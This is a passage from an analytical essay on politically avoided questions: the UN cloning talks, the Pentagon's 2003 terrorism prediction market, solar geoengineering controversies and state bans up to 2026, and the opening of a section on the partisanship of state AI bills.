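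Britain's ranking is certain, because its delegate stated it. The evidence for Costa Rica's and the United States' rankings is indirect. Both countries opposed a separate treaty on reproductive cloning year after year, but they may have hoped that the other side would give in first. When the committee shelved both drafts in November 2004, Catholic News Agency (2004) reported that pro-life organizations were claiming victory. But campaigners often claim victory, and these groups had also gained a declaration whose first draft was close to their position.

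Belgium presented its draft as a compromise because it allowed countries to ban all cloning. But the draft also listed national regulation of research cloning among the acceptable policies, so for Costa Rica it may have been worse than a treaty that did not mention research cloning at all. In October 2004 China withdrew its objection to including rules on research cloning in the treaty. This concession had the same drawback for Costa Rica, which did not want anyone to regulate research cloning as a legitimate activity.

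One side would have had to give up more than the other, though. A total ban would have required Britain to end research it licensed, while a narrow treaty would have required no change in Costa Rican law. France had banned both kinds of cloning at home by August 2004 but still asked the committee to separate them. Belgium warned that a treaty would achieve little without the countries that did the relevant science. Since a treaty binds only the states that join it, this was a good reason to start with the part that all countries would accept.

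### The declaration of March 2005

After the American presidential election in November 2004, Italy proposed a non-binding declaration in place of a treaty. Mohamed Bennouna, the Moroccan chairman of the legal committee, told The Washington Times (2004) that an international split over cloning would have been "unbearable". The committee agreed to discuss Italy's text in February, but it was still divided then. Belgium tried to replace the clause on banning cloning and lost by 55 votes to 52, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005).

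On March 8, 2005, the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it. The text asks states to outlaw all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the ...". This wording can mean that all cloning is incompatible with dignity and the protection of life, or that states should ban only the kinds that are. A United Nations press release on the vote shows that delegates read it both ways. Britain voted against the declaration because it might amount to a call for a total ban. South Africa abstained, called the wording deliberately ambiguous and said that research cloning was consistent with it.

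The vote is a poor guide to what governments thought about embryos. Norway, France and Canada banned research cloning at home but voted no. Norway objected that there was no consensus. Canada had complained in February that the negotiations had strayed into reproductive rights, which suggests it was worried about abortion as well as cloning. Germany voted yes in both rounds, but its delegate said after the February vote that it was not a day to celebrate.

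Spain changed sides. Under the conservative Partido Popular, it had introduced the total-ban draft in 2002 and spoken against postponement in 2003. The Socialists won the March 2004 election, and a year later Spain voted against the declaration and said it favored research cloning. This fits the account of Spain as a country where left and right compete over moral questions, and it shows that a single election could change a country's position at the UN.

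### Open debate or avoidance

Cloning was not off-limits at the UN in these years. The committee began by hearing five experts on genetics and bioethics. Delegates from every region discussed cloning at length, defended unpopular positions and had their votes recorded by name. Governments that wanted a total ban considered a narrow treaty and gave moral reasons for rejecting it.

Even so, the committee never voted on either draft treaty. That part of the outcome was a nondecision by Bachrach and Baratz's definition, but the delegates reached it through open procedural moves. Some of them also valued unity for its own sake. The Islamic states asked both sides not to force a vote, then abstained as a group in February 2005 because the vote went ahead. In a committee that usually works by consensus, delegates may see a vote as a failure even when it would settle the question.

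Almost nobody would argue that reproductive cloning deserved consideration. At the meeting in November 2001, Grenada's delegate proposed a convention "on" or "concerning" the practice instead of "against" it, so that the committee could fairly consider the argument that a ban would drive research underground. He withdrew the proposal at the same meeting, in light of the views he had heard. Others may have withheld support for fear of being associated with cloning, but most probably just disagreed. Early attempts to clone animals had produced many miscarriages and deformed newborns, which was reason enough to oppose trying it on people.

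### What happened afterward

The General Assembly did not resume the treaty negotiations. In 2008 UNESCO asked its International Bioethics Committee, a panel of independent experts, whether governments should try again. The panel studied the question until 2011, but its members and governments could not agree on a new treaty. In 2015 it recommended a binding ban on reproductive cloning, and governments again took no action. Officials may have been unwilling to repeat the earlier quarrel. They also had less reason to hurry, because the doctors who had promised cloned babies never produced any.

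Research cloning lost some of its urgency too. A South Korean team announced in 2004 that it had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, but investigators later found that the team had fabricated its results. Scientists in Oregon became the first to obtain such cells in 2013. By then, researchers could turn ordinary adult cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, with many of the same benefits and no need for an embryo.

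While the UN failed to agree on a treaty, some national parliaments passed their own laws. Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001 and continued to license research cloning. Australia voted for the UN declaration in 2005, but the next year its parliament legalized research cloning under license in a conscience vote. The US House of Representatives passed bans on both kinds of cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not, partly because many senators wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. Federal law still does not specifically ban either kind, although several states have their own bans.

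## The Pentagon's prediction market of 2003

In 2003, the US Department of Defense dropped a research project about a day after two senators attacked it. The project, the Policy Analysis Market, would have let people bet small sums on political and military developments in the Middle East. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, was paying for it.

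### How prices yield probabilities

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. Suppose a contract pays $1 if American troops leave Saudi Arabia within a year, and it sells for 30 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 40 percent expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 20 percent sells. The price settles where the two sides balance, and an observer can read a price of 30 cents as a probability of roughly 30 percent. The estimate is rough because rich or reckless traders influence the price more than poor or cautious ones.

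Contracts can also cover combinations of events. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the troops leave and unrest increases, and it sells for 12 cents. The implied chance of more unrest if the troops leave is then 12/30, or 40 percent. If another contract pays $1 if unrest increases, whether or not the troops leave, and sells for 25 cents, the implied chance of more unrest if they stay is 13/70, or about 19 percent. These prices don't prove that withdrawal is dangerous, though an official might conclude that it is. A government might withdraw its troops because it sees unrest coming.

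The designers mainly wanted to test combinations like these. Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design the market, describes the plan in his history of the project, *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would forecast political instability, economic growth, military activity and American involvement in eight countries, quarter by quarter. They would also forecast some wider quantities, including American military casualties and Western deaths from terrorism. That made about a hundred basic markets and a vast number of combinations.

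With so many markets, each would have had few traders. In an early trial, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then developed an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and will trade with anyone. In laboratory tests, six traders using such a program set 255 separate prices in five minutes, and the market maker was the most accurate of the methods the team compared. Such a program loses money to well-informed traders, so the designers set aside $50,000 for its losses and limited bets to a few tens of dollars.

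### July 28 and 29

On Monday, July 28, Democratic senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota held a press conference about the project. According to the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), they showed a page from its website with sample contracts on whether the king of Jordan would be overthrown, whether the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would be assassinated, and whether North Korea would launch a missile attack. A fourth sample, on whether the United States would recognize Palestine, got less attention. Dorgan called the plan "unbelievably stupid", and Wyden called a federal betting parlor on atrocities "grotesque".

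In *DARPA and the Futures Market*, a Senate speech the same day, Dorgan (2003) added a biological attack on Israel to the examples he said were on the website. The senators' letter to DARPA, reproduced in Scoop's *DARPA's FutureMAP*, attributes that example to a report by the agency, so DARPA itself had chosen it when explaining the research to Congress.

DARPA defended the project that Monday in a statement, which SpaceWar quotes in part, that said futures markets were often better than expert opinions. Hanson, however, recalls that the agency said nothing. Dorgan said the next day that within a couple of hours of the press conference, the Pentagon had removed the page the senators had shown (Federal Document Clearing House, *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon*, 2003).

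On Tuesday morning John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, announced that he had contacted the program's director and that the Pentagon had agreed to stop (Mark, 2003, *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*). Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, read about the market in the newspaper on his way to another Senate hearing. He told the senators there that he would end it and that DARPA had perhaps been "too imaginative" (The Washington Times, 2003).

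The market belonged to an office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan, notorious for his part in the Iran-Contra scandal. Dorgan said that whoever had thought up the market should no longer be on the public payroll. By July 31 the senators were responding to news of Poindexter's resignation (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Dorgan Continue Call for Closure of "Terrorism Information Awareness" Program*, 2003), and he left in August. Poindexter had taken over the program after he joined DARPA in 2002 and had not thought up the market himself. Michael Foster, a program manager at the National Science Foundation, had persuaded DARPA to fund research on prediction markets in 2000.

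### What the senators knew

Wyden told reporters he and Dorgan were relying "on the Web site alone". He said anyone could trade after choosing a user name and putting money down, and that terrorists might bet on their own attacks. Dorgan said trading would start on October 1, with up to 10,000 traders by January. According to Hanson, the team planned to begin on September 1 with 100 testers, each given $100, and to admit the public in January.

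Some of this information was already public. The designers had published a conference paper, *The policy analysis market* (2003), in June, and *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market* lists a television interview and newspaper articles from March. Hanson says that between the accusation and the cancellation, nobody from Congress asked whether the accusation was true or whether the team could drop the offensive parts.

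Hanson says the accusation that people would bet on individual terrorist attacks is false. That fairly describes the main design, which mostly concerned national indicators, but the website did advertise bets on an assassination and a missile attack. Dorgan was also right that people could have bet on the number of American soldiers killed. Wyden said DARPA never answered his letter asking for details about its research, including this program. Even readers interested in such markets were confused. Daniel (2003), in *Hayekian markets reconsidered*, a skeptical blog post from the following week, could not tell whether the market was for specialists or the public, or whether it would trade on assassinations or only on indices of stability.

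The plan was worse in one respect than the senators thought, because DARPA's subsidy would have paid part of the winnings. The senators assured reporters that losing traders, not the government, would pay the winners.

### Was it the taboo?

Wyden objected to the market on moral grounds, saying that betting on terrorism was wrong and that academic discussion of forecasting missed the point. As with other offers to trade in something sacred, people were offended that anyone would even consider the idea. The senators rejected the project after considering it, though they had seen only a sketch of it. Wolfowitz's decision is a better example of avoidance, because he had first read about the project that morning and can't have evaluated it.

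The Pentagon may have had another reason to give in so quickly. Poindexter's office also ran Total Information Awareness, later renamed Terrorism Information Awareness, a plan to search huge databases for signs of terrorism. The plan had alarmed people concerned about privacy, and the Senate's defense spending bill would have ended its funding. Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD’s Terrorism Futures Market* (2003) reported that the two senators wanted to keep this provision in negotiations with the House. They openly used the market as further evidence against the office. Congress closed the office about two months later, so the market would probably have lost its funding even if nobody had noticed the sample contracts.

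The cancellation also went further than the complaint, ending the whole FutureMAP research program. This included a second firm's markets, which did not yet have topics, and half a dozen new $100,000 projects. Party conflict doesn't explain any of this, since Republicans helped end the project and nobody in either party seems to have had a reason to defend it.

### Hanson's study of the press

Hanson later tested whether journalists who knew more about the market liked it better. Independent raters scored the impression that 396 articles gave of it on a seven-point scale, as Econlib (2005) describes. He had no direct measure of what the journalists knew, so he used six indirect signs:

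- the article mentioned someone with firsthand knowledge;
- it appeared longer after the first attack;
- it was longer;
- it was news rather than opinion;
- the publication was more prestigious;
- the publication came out less often.

In Hanson's regression, all six signs that an article was well informed predicted more favorable coverage of the market. According to the abstract, reproduced in *terrorism futures*, the regression predicted a solidly favorable impression from a 2,000-word news article that mentioned an insider and appeared in a prestigious monthly a hundred days later. Hanson concluded that government policy reflected the uninformed view.

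The pattern is believable, but it doesn't show that the market was a good idea. Insiders were likely to be people who had worked on it, such as Hanson, and journalists who spoke to them would have heard the case in its favor. A monthly magazine also has more reason to print a surprising defense than to repeat a condemnation that everyone has read. One Econlib reader suggested that it takes time to develop a rationale for a bad idea. Hanson had an obvious interest in the result, although using independent raters reduced the risk of bias in judging the articles. The study is better evidence that favorable coverage became more common after the Pentagon had made its decision. By then, no official had much to gain by reopening it.

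### The critics' objections

DARPA had anticipated some of the objections. *FutureMap*, its web page about the program, listed resisting manipulation and making payment ethically satisfactory among the problems for researchers to solve.

Wyden worried that terrorists would place bets to mislead the American authorities. The usual reply is that anyone who pushes a price away from the truth creates easy profits for traders who know better. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004) presents a model in which manipulation can make prices more accurate by attracting informed traders. But this correction depends on those traders having enough money to move the price back. A hundred testers might have known too little about an obscure question, and a limit on individual bets does little to stop someone who can open many accounts.

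The criticism that the market would create perverse incentives was weak when applied to the planned experiment. Nobody would finance an attack with winnings of a few tens of dollars, and a terrorist who wanted to profit could already bet against airline shares. The criticism would be stronger for a larger market, because larger stakes would encourage experts to do research but also reward people who could cause an event or leak a secret.

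Wyden called the evidence for such markets sketchy. The best evidence came from elections, for which the University of Iowa had run a market since 1988. Its officials said the market had beaten the polls 76 percent of the time, according to Nextgov's *Is there a future for futures trading?* (2004). But knowledge of voters' intentions is spread across the public, and pollsters constantly measure those intentions, while only a few people know about a terrorist plot. A warning that helps the police prevent an attack also looks wrong afterward, because the attack never happens and anyone who bet on it loses. These were good reasons to distrust a market on terrorism, but weaker reasons to cancel a cheap experiment meant to measure accuracy, especially as most of its questions concerned slower changes, such as economic growth.

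Dorgan's diplomatic objection was harder to answer. He asked how the king of Jordan, an ally, would feel if he learned that the Pentagon was taking bets on his overthrow. The designers could have removed that example, but any useful forecast of instability in Jordan would have raised much the same problem.

In a debate below the Econlib article, a critic also doubted that five months had been enough for the team to settle the practical questions a real exchange faces, such as who may trade, who holds the deposits and how it resolves disputes. Hanson answered that the team had tested prototype software and was a month from starting with its first 100 users.

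### The return of forecasting

Officials avoided government betting markets for longer than they avoided forecasting. In 2006 the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published an article in favor of prediction markets. By 2010 the intelligence agencies had an internal market on a classified network, where analysts traded without real money.

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, began a public forecasting tournament. Over four years IARPA asked hundreds of questions about world politics, some much like the 2003 samples, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who had both studied taboo trade-offs, led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Most of its forecasters gave probabilities in surveys, and the team scored these probabilities against what happened.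 Hanson worked on a rival team at George Mason University, and IARPA paid that team to run a combinatorial market in which traders bet points.

Eight years after the Pentagon closed Hanson's market, another agency, IARPA, was funding him to run a similar project without real-money betting. Fear doesn't explain the whole delay, since IARPA didn't exist until 2006. The new project's questions about violence caused no comparable outcry, which suggests that the betting had offended people more than the forecasting.

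The forecasts seem to have lost little accuracy without real money. In an experiment within the tournament, which Atanasov and colleagues published in 2017, more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events either in surveys or in a play-money market. The market beat a simple average of the survey answers. Surveys of forecasters working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent answers and to people with good records, and adjusted the combined forecasts for excessive caution. The experiment did not test how a real-money market would have done.

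Real-money markets returned through private companies. A 2010 law let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal futures regulator, ban contracts on terrorism, assassination or war if it found them contrary to the public interest, and the commission adopted a rule against them the following year. It also tried to stop the exchange Kalshi from offering election contracts, but lost in court in 2024 and dropped its appeal in May 2025. By then Kalshi and its rival Polymarket were popular enough that Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson* discussed them as a familiar part of American life. In February 2026 the CFTC withdrew a proposed ban on election and sports contracts. Several states still opposed the exchanges, mainly because they regarded sports contracts as unlicensed gambling.

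Allowing a private exchange is politically easier than running one, since no agency has to choose the questions or pay the winners. But insiders can still trade on what they know. In January 2026 an anonymous trader on Polymarket made about $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before American forces captured him. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, responded with a bill to stop federal officials from trading on what they learn in office.

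## Solar geoengineering, 2006–2026

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. Two separate controversies have made it an awkward subject. Many scientists and environmentalists avoided it because they feared governments would use it as an excuse not to cut emissions. More recently, some American legislators have tried to ban it because they, or the people who write to them, believe aircraft are already secretly spraying the sky.

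### How it would work

The best-studied method imitates volcanic eruptions. Aircraft or balloons would carry sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, where it would form tiny particles that scatter sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 10 million tonnes of sulfur into the stratosphere, and the Earth's surface cooled by an average of about 0.5°C over the following year.

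In *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006), the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen used the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo to estimate roughly how much sulfur would offset a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. Six months after the eruption, 6 million tonnes of sulfur were still aloft and offset 4.5 watts of heating per square meter, or 0.75 watts per million tonnes. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square meter, so canceling it would take about 5.3 million tonnes (4/0.75). The particles fall out within one or two years, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. At Crutzen's price of $25 billion per million tonnes, this would cost $65 billion to $130 billion a year. A single large country could afford that, which is one reason the idea worries people.

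Reflecting sunlight does not remove carbon dioxide, which would keep making the oceans more acidic. It could also damage the ozone layer and change rainfall, helping some regions and harming others. Crutzen saw the ability to stop at short notice as an advantage. But if greenhouse gases had kept building up, the warming that reflection had prevented would occur within a few years of stopping.

### The scientists' taboo

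Crutzen's essay is known mainly for its remark that research on solar geoengineering "should not be tabooed". He wrote that sulfur pollution near the ground was killing more than 500,000 people a year but also cooling the planet, so cleaning it up would add to global warming. He considered cutting greenhouse gases by far the better answer, but called attempts to do so "grossly unsuccessful". He warned against using his proposal to justify weak climate policy.

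The journal printed the essay alongside several critical commentaries. *Geo-engineering in vogue* (Gavin 2006), a post on a blog by climate scientists, called this unusual. In one commentary, Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that some people had opposed publishing the essay even after peer review, for reasons that were not wholly scientific. SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026) collected researchers' memories of the essay for its twentieth anniversary. Govindasamy Bala, who had published some of the first computer simulations of solar geoengineering, recalls that talking about it was taboo. Ben Kravitz entered the field in 2007 and read everything published on it in a couple of days.

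Officials had been more willing than scientists to discuss the idea. Ina Möller, a political scientist who also wrote for SRM360, points out that President Johnson's science advisers suggested spreading reflective particles over the oceans in 1965. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered sulfur injection in 1983 and judged it too uncertain. American and British research bodies held workshops in 2003 and 2004, and Möller thinks this activity may have done as much as Crutzen to get research going. The taboo was therefore mostly among scientists, and it was weakening before Crutzen wrote.

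His reputation probably did matter, though. The suspicion Loury describes was hard to apply to a man who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer and called emission cuts the main priority. A younger scientist who published the same essay might have looked like an ally of the oil industry.

### Whether the fear was justified

Protection against a risk can make people more careless about it, which economists call moral hazard. Several researchers have tested whether hearing about solar geoengineering has this effect. In a German experiment that Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz published in 2016, more than 650 people could give up money to pay for emission cuts. Those who had learned about sulfur injection paid for more cuts than those who had not. In an American experiment by Raimi and colleagues (2019), however, people who read about geoengineering as a major solution worried less about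 climate change and gave less support to cutting emissions. Support for cutting emissions was also lower among people who read a description of geoengineering as disastrous.

Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had groups play a game in which they had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, could use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to ordinary measures. The others kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But like the person in Bachrach and Baratz's footnote, policymakers feared a reaction that would not have come. They expected the others to contribute less, and so avoided geoengineering even when it would have left everyone better off.

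These results suggest that the fear is exaggerated for the public. They are much weaker evidence about governments and oil companies, which have far more to gain from delay than someone playing a game for small sums. In July 2026 a former adviser to President Trump made an argument that environmentalists had expected for twenty years. The adviser said Republicans should embrace the research partly because it might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline, according to Hiar (2026), in *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*.

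POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research* (2026), a briefing by the British Parliament's science office, reports that some of the experts it consulted blamed fear of moral hazard for delays in setting rules for research.

### The Harvard experiment

Harvard scientists planned an outdoor experiment called SCoPEx. A balloon would release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust in the stratosphere, then fly back through the plume to measure it. They wanted to start in June 2021 with a test flight that would release nothing, launched from a space center near Kiruna in northern Sweden.

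In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Sámi people of northern Europe, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking the organizers of a Harvard solar geoengineering project to cancel a balloon flight. They objected that nobody had consulted the Sámi, over whose land the balloon would fly, and that a technology that could affect the whole world needed international agreement before anyone developed it. They also thought the technology would distract from cutting emissions. At the end of March Harvard's advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted the public in Sweden, and the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

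The scientists' defenders correctly said that a flight without particles could harm no one. But its purpose was to prepare for flights with particles, so it was not unreasonable for the Sámi to object early. They gave their reasons openly, and those reasons concerned the technology itself. The Swedish government's role is harder to classify, because a company it owned dropped the flight without ministers publicly deciding whether Sweden should host such research.

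In 2012, after a dispute over a patent and the lack of rules, British scientists canceled a test that would have sprayed water using a balloon and hose. In 2024, the city of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington team from spraying salt water from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier. Consultants hired by the city found no health risk, according to KPCW's *Utah senator reintroduces bill to address chemtrail conspiracy theory* (2026).

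### Two failures at the United Nations

Governments first took a collective position in 2010, when the parties to the UN's biodiversity convention asked one another not to allow geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was enough scientific evidence to justify it. C2G2's *Governance for a Ban on Geoengineering* calls this a de facto moratorium. But the request isn't binding, it exempts small, controlled scientific studies, and the United States has never joined the convention.

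Switzerland then tried twice to get the UN Environment Assembly, where all member states discuss environmental policy, to examine the subject. In March 2019 it and several other countries proposed an official study of geoengineering and how governments might control it. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the proposal, and Switzerland withdrew it. In February 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert group on solar geoengineering alone. African governments, supported by Colombia, Mexico and some Pacific island states, feared that such a group would make the technology respectable, and wanted the Assembly to oppose any use of it. Switzerland withdrew that proposal too.

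The African governments had a policy on geoengineering and, like Costa Rica in the cloning talks, thought that a seemingly modest step would concede the main point. They were not avoiding the subject, although blocking proposals that would only have produced information looks like avoidance. American and Saudi diplomats said they preferred to leave the matter to the UN's existing panel of climate scientists. Both countries were also large oil producers with little wish for new environmental rules, so it is difficult to tell whether geoengineering itself bothered them.

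### The non-use proposal

In January 2022 a group of scholars led by the political scientist Frank Biermann published an open letter calling for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering, and hundreds of researchers have since signed it. Governments that joined would promise five things:

- not to let their national agencies fund the development of the technology;
- to ban outdoor experiments on their territory;
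- to grant no patents for it;
- not to deploy it, even if others had developed it;
- to oppose making it a policy option in international bodies, including in assessments by the UN's climate panel.

The argument would hold even if the technology worked. Solar geoengineering would have to run for decades, perhaps longer, and somebody would have to decide how much to cool the planet and who should bear the side effects. The signatories think no existing institution could make these decisions fairly, and they expect a few powerful countries would make them for everyone. They also expect the mere prospect of a cheap remedy to weaken efforts to cut emissions. They compare their proposal with existing agreements on land mines and chemical weapons, through which governments gave up technologies they knew how to make.

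This is a considered moral position, and the signatories want governments to decide openly to adopt it. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes it too broadly, as a call to end public funding of scientific research into the field. The proposal targets developing the technology and would leave ordinary climate science alone. In practice the two overlap, because researchers can use the same computer model to predict where the rain would fail and to work out where to spray. The last promise is also in tension with the rest, because it would discourage the world's main climate assessors from telling governments about an option that other countries might be considering.

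Groups such as DSG, an American organization that wants public oversight of the research, usually reply that prohibition could push the work into private hands and deprive governments of evidence they need. DSG made this argument to POST. The signatories might answer that their proposal covers private work too, because it would ban outdoor tests and patents. But a ban binds only the countries that adopt it, and particles released over one country spread to others.

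### Chemtrails

Jet engines leave white trails because the water vapor in their exhaust freezes in cold air. Since the late 1990s, some people have believed that the trails are "chemtrails", chemicals that the government secretly sprays to control the weather or harm the population. There is no evidence for this. In a 2016 survey of 77 specialists in atmospheric chemistry and pollution, 76 said they had seen no sign of a secret spraying program.

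Solar geoengineering is a real proposal that resembles what believers in chemtrails feared. In 2024 Tennessee became the first state to ban the technology. The preamble to the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 709* (2024) calls it "documented" that the federal government or its agents may conduct geoengineering experiments, possibly in Tennessee. PolitiFact's *A Tennessee bill doesn’t prove chemtrails are real* (2024) gave its lowest rating to social media posts that treated the bill as proof of chemtrails. Florida passed a ban in 2025, and Louisiana also has one.

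Most other attempts have failed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026), which opposes the bans, legislators in 29 states introduced 70 such bills in the latest session and passed one. In Utah, Senator Ron Winterton told KPCW that he believed the spraying was happening and had received about 5,000 emails, texts and pictures about it. A fellow Republican worried about making state employees investigate ordinary contrails. Wyoming's House rejected a ban 38 to 24 in February 2026, according to Wyoming Public Media's *‘Chemtrail’ legislation ban is nixed, but cloud seeding approval moves forward* (2026). But a year earlier, Wyoming's legislators had ended the state's aerial cloud seeding, an old method of getting a little more snow from winter storms, even though the state's water managers wanted to keep it.

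### What the laws forbid

Tennessee's one-sentence law prohibits the intentional release of any substance or apparatus into the air "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". It has no exception for research and specifies no penalty.

Florida's law is much tougher. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to geoengineering and weather modification activities* (2025) makes a violation a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. The state must set up a website where people can report suspected geoengineering or weather modification, and public airports must report to the state each month any aircraft equipped for these activities or lose state funding.

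Neither law applies to computer modeling or laboratory work, which make up most of the research. It is less clear whether the laws cover outdoor experiments. A scientist who releases a kilogram of dust to see how the grains clump together is not trying to cool anything, and could argue that the "express purpose" is missing. But few scientists would risk a felony charge to test that argument, and a university's lawyers would probably advise against it, so the laws may deter such experiments even if they don't prohibit them.

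Florida also took away its environment department's authority to study weather modification. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) found no sign that the department had ever used that authority, and nobody had applied for a weather modification license in ten years. As far as anyone knew, no weather modification was happening in the state. The change resembles the North Carolina law on sea levels.

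The risks of large-scale geoengineering are poorly understood, as Tennessee's preamble also states and many signatories of the non-use letter would agree. That is a respectable argument for a ban, but a state that wants to protect its people from those risks has little reason to stop its own scientists from studying them.

### Washington

In 2023 the White House published a research plan for solar geoengineering at Congress's request. The plan did not endorse using the technology. Under President Trump, officials have mostly spoken about it in response to people who fear it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has supported state bans. In July 2025 the EPA published web pages explaining that contrails are ordinary condensation, while its head, Lee Zeldin, said he shared people's concerns about geoengineering. According to KPCW, the agency knew of only two geoengineering attempts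 in the United States, the Alameda test and a small company's balloons.

Proposals in Congress go further than the state laws. In February 2026 Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, introduced a bill to ban geoengineering and cloud seeding nationwide, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Fleetwood says in *Federal Bill Would Ban Geoengineering, Aerosol Injection, and Weather Modification Nationwide*, a newsletter article that urges readers to back the bill, that it would also end federally funded research. That would include computer modeling, which the state laws don't restrict. The same month ICAN (2026), a group best known for opposing vaccine mandates, publicized a 2021 National Science Foundation grant of nearly $400,000 for climate simulations and urged the agency to stop funding such work. Opponents of some NIH-funded research used a similar method in 2003, when they circulated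 a list of grants.

*Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) comes closest to testimony that American and European officials are avoiding the subject in public. Cynthia Scharf, a former UN official, told a workshop in September that the conversation was shifting "mostly behind closed doors". Craig Segall, who used to help run California's air pollution agency, said that many members of Congress, mostly on the left, were curious about solar geoengineering. Both work for organizations concerned with climate policy and may overestimate how many officials agree with them, but their account fits politicians' incentives. A Democrat who raises the subject can expect opposition from environmentalists, and a Republican from constituents who believe contrails are chemical spraying. Neither party has an obvious reason to defend the research, as was also the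 case with the Pentagon's prediction market.

### Britain

Britain has openly paid for the research. In April 2025 the Natural Environment Research Council put £10 million into four projects, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Geoengineering* (2025). In May the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to fund risky science, announced a £56.8 million program that includes five small outdoor experiments. One is meant to carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere and back. Others involve spraying seawater to brighten clouds or pumping water onto Arctic sea ice to thicken it.

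As conditions of the funding, an international committee oversees the outdoor work, and each field trial must be assessed for its risks and effects. The research council also paid for a public dialogue in which ordinary people discussed the subject at length with specialists. The government says it opposes deploying the technology and has no plans to do so.

Solar geoengineering also has opponents in Britain. In 2025 Parliament debated a petition to make geoengineering illegal (Boselius 2025, *UK Parliament Debates a Petition on Making Geoengineering Illegal*, SRM360). The Oxford physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert has argued that field trials should not go ahead without national or international regulation. Ministers answered questions but kept the program.

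They have done so partly by distancing themselves from the experiments. When members of Parliament ask about the work, ministers reply that ARIA is an independent body. Parliament exempted ARIA from freedom-of-information requests when it created the agency, and ARIA did not plan a public consultation on its program. An official who can point to an independent funder doesn't have to defend each experiment. This makes the subject safer to fund, but it also makes it harder for opponents to find anyone to argue with.

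### What companies did

Make Sunsets, a small Californian company, began launching balloons filled with sulfur dioxide over Mexico in 2022 without asking permission. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would ban solar geoengineering. The company moved its launches to the United States, where it sells "cooling credits". By 2026 it claimed to have released 213 balloons (LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* (2026)). The amounts of sulfur dioxide are far too small to affect the climate.

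Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is developing its own reflective particle. It raised $60 million in October 2025, apparently more than any public program had committed to a single team. Its investors are betting that governments will one day pay for cooling. *Qui finance et qui paie* (Sanborn and Sapinski 2026), a study published by the non-use campaign, estimates that funding for the whole field rose from under $6 million in 2020 to $120 million in 2025, with Stardust accounting for half of the 2025 total. Public money still makes up about half of the roughly $340 million in funding since 2007 that POST counts.

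Stardust raised its money months after Britain had announced the largest public program in the field, so public research doesn't keep investors away. It does give officials independent evidence for judging what a company offers to sell them. American officials have a research plan from 2023 and, in Florida, a department that may no longer study the subject.

By late 2026, people in the field were becoming less hesitant. In October, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a closed three-day summit on intervening in the climate, according to Heatmap News. A month earlier, a UN Environment Programme report had concluded that the evidence did not support solar geoengineering as a viable response to climate change. *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the European Union is offering €35 million for research on how to detect solar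 geoengineering, in case a government or company starts it secretly.

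## How AI bills became partisan in American state legislatures

Solar geoengineering has few defenders in either American party, but both parties were willing to legislate on AI. State legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, and a few passed almost without opposition. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) ask why these bills met so little opposition and why that became less common. They look for partisan triggers, which are features of a proposal that make legislators divide along party lines.

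### The survey and the laws

In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices replied, a little under 2 percent, though they came from 44 states. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all legislators. People who answer a survey about AI are probably also more interested in it than their colleagues.

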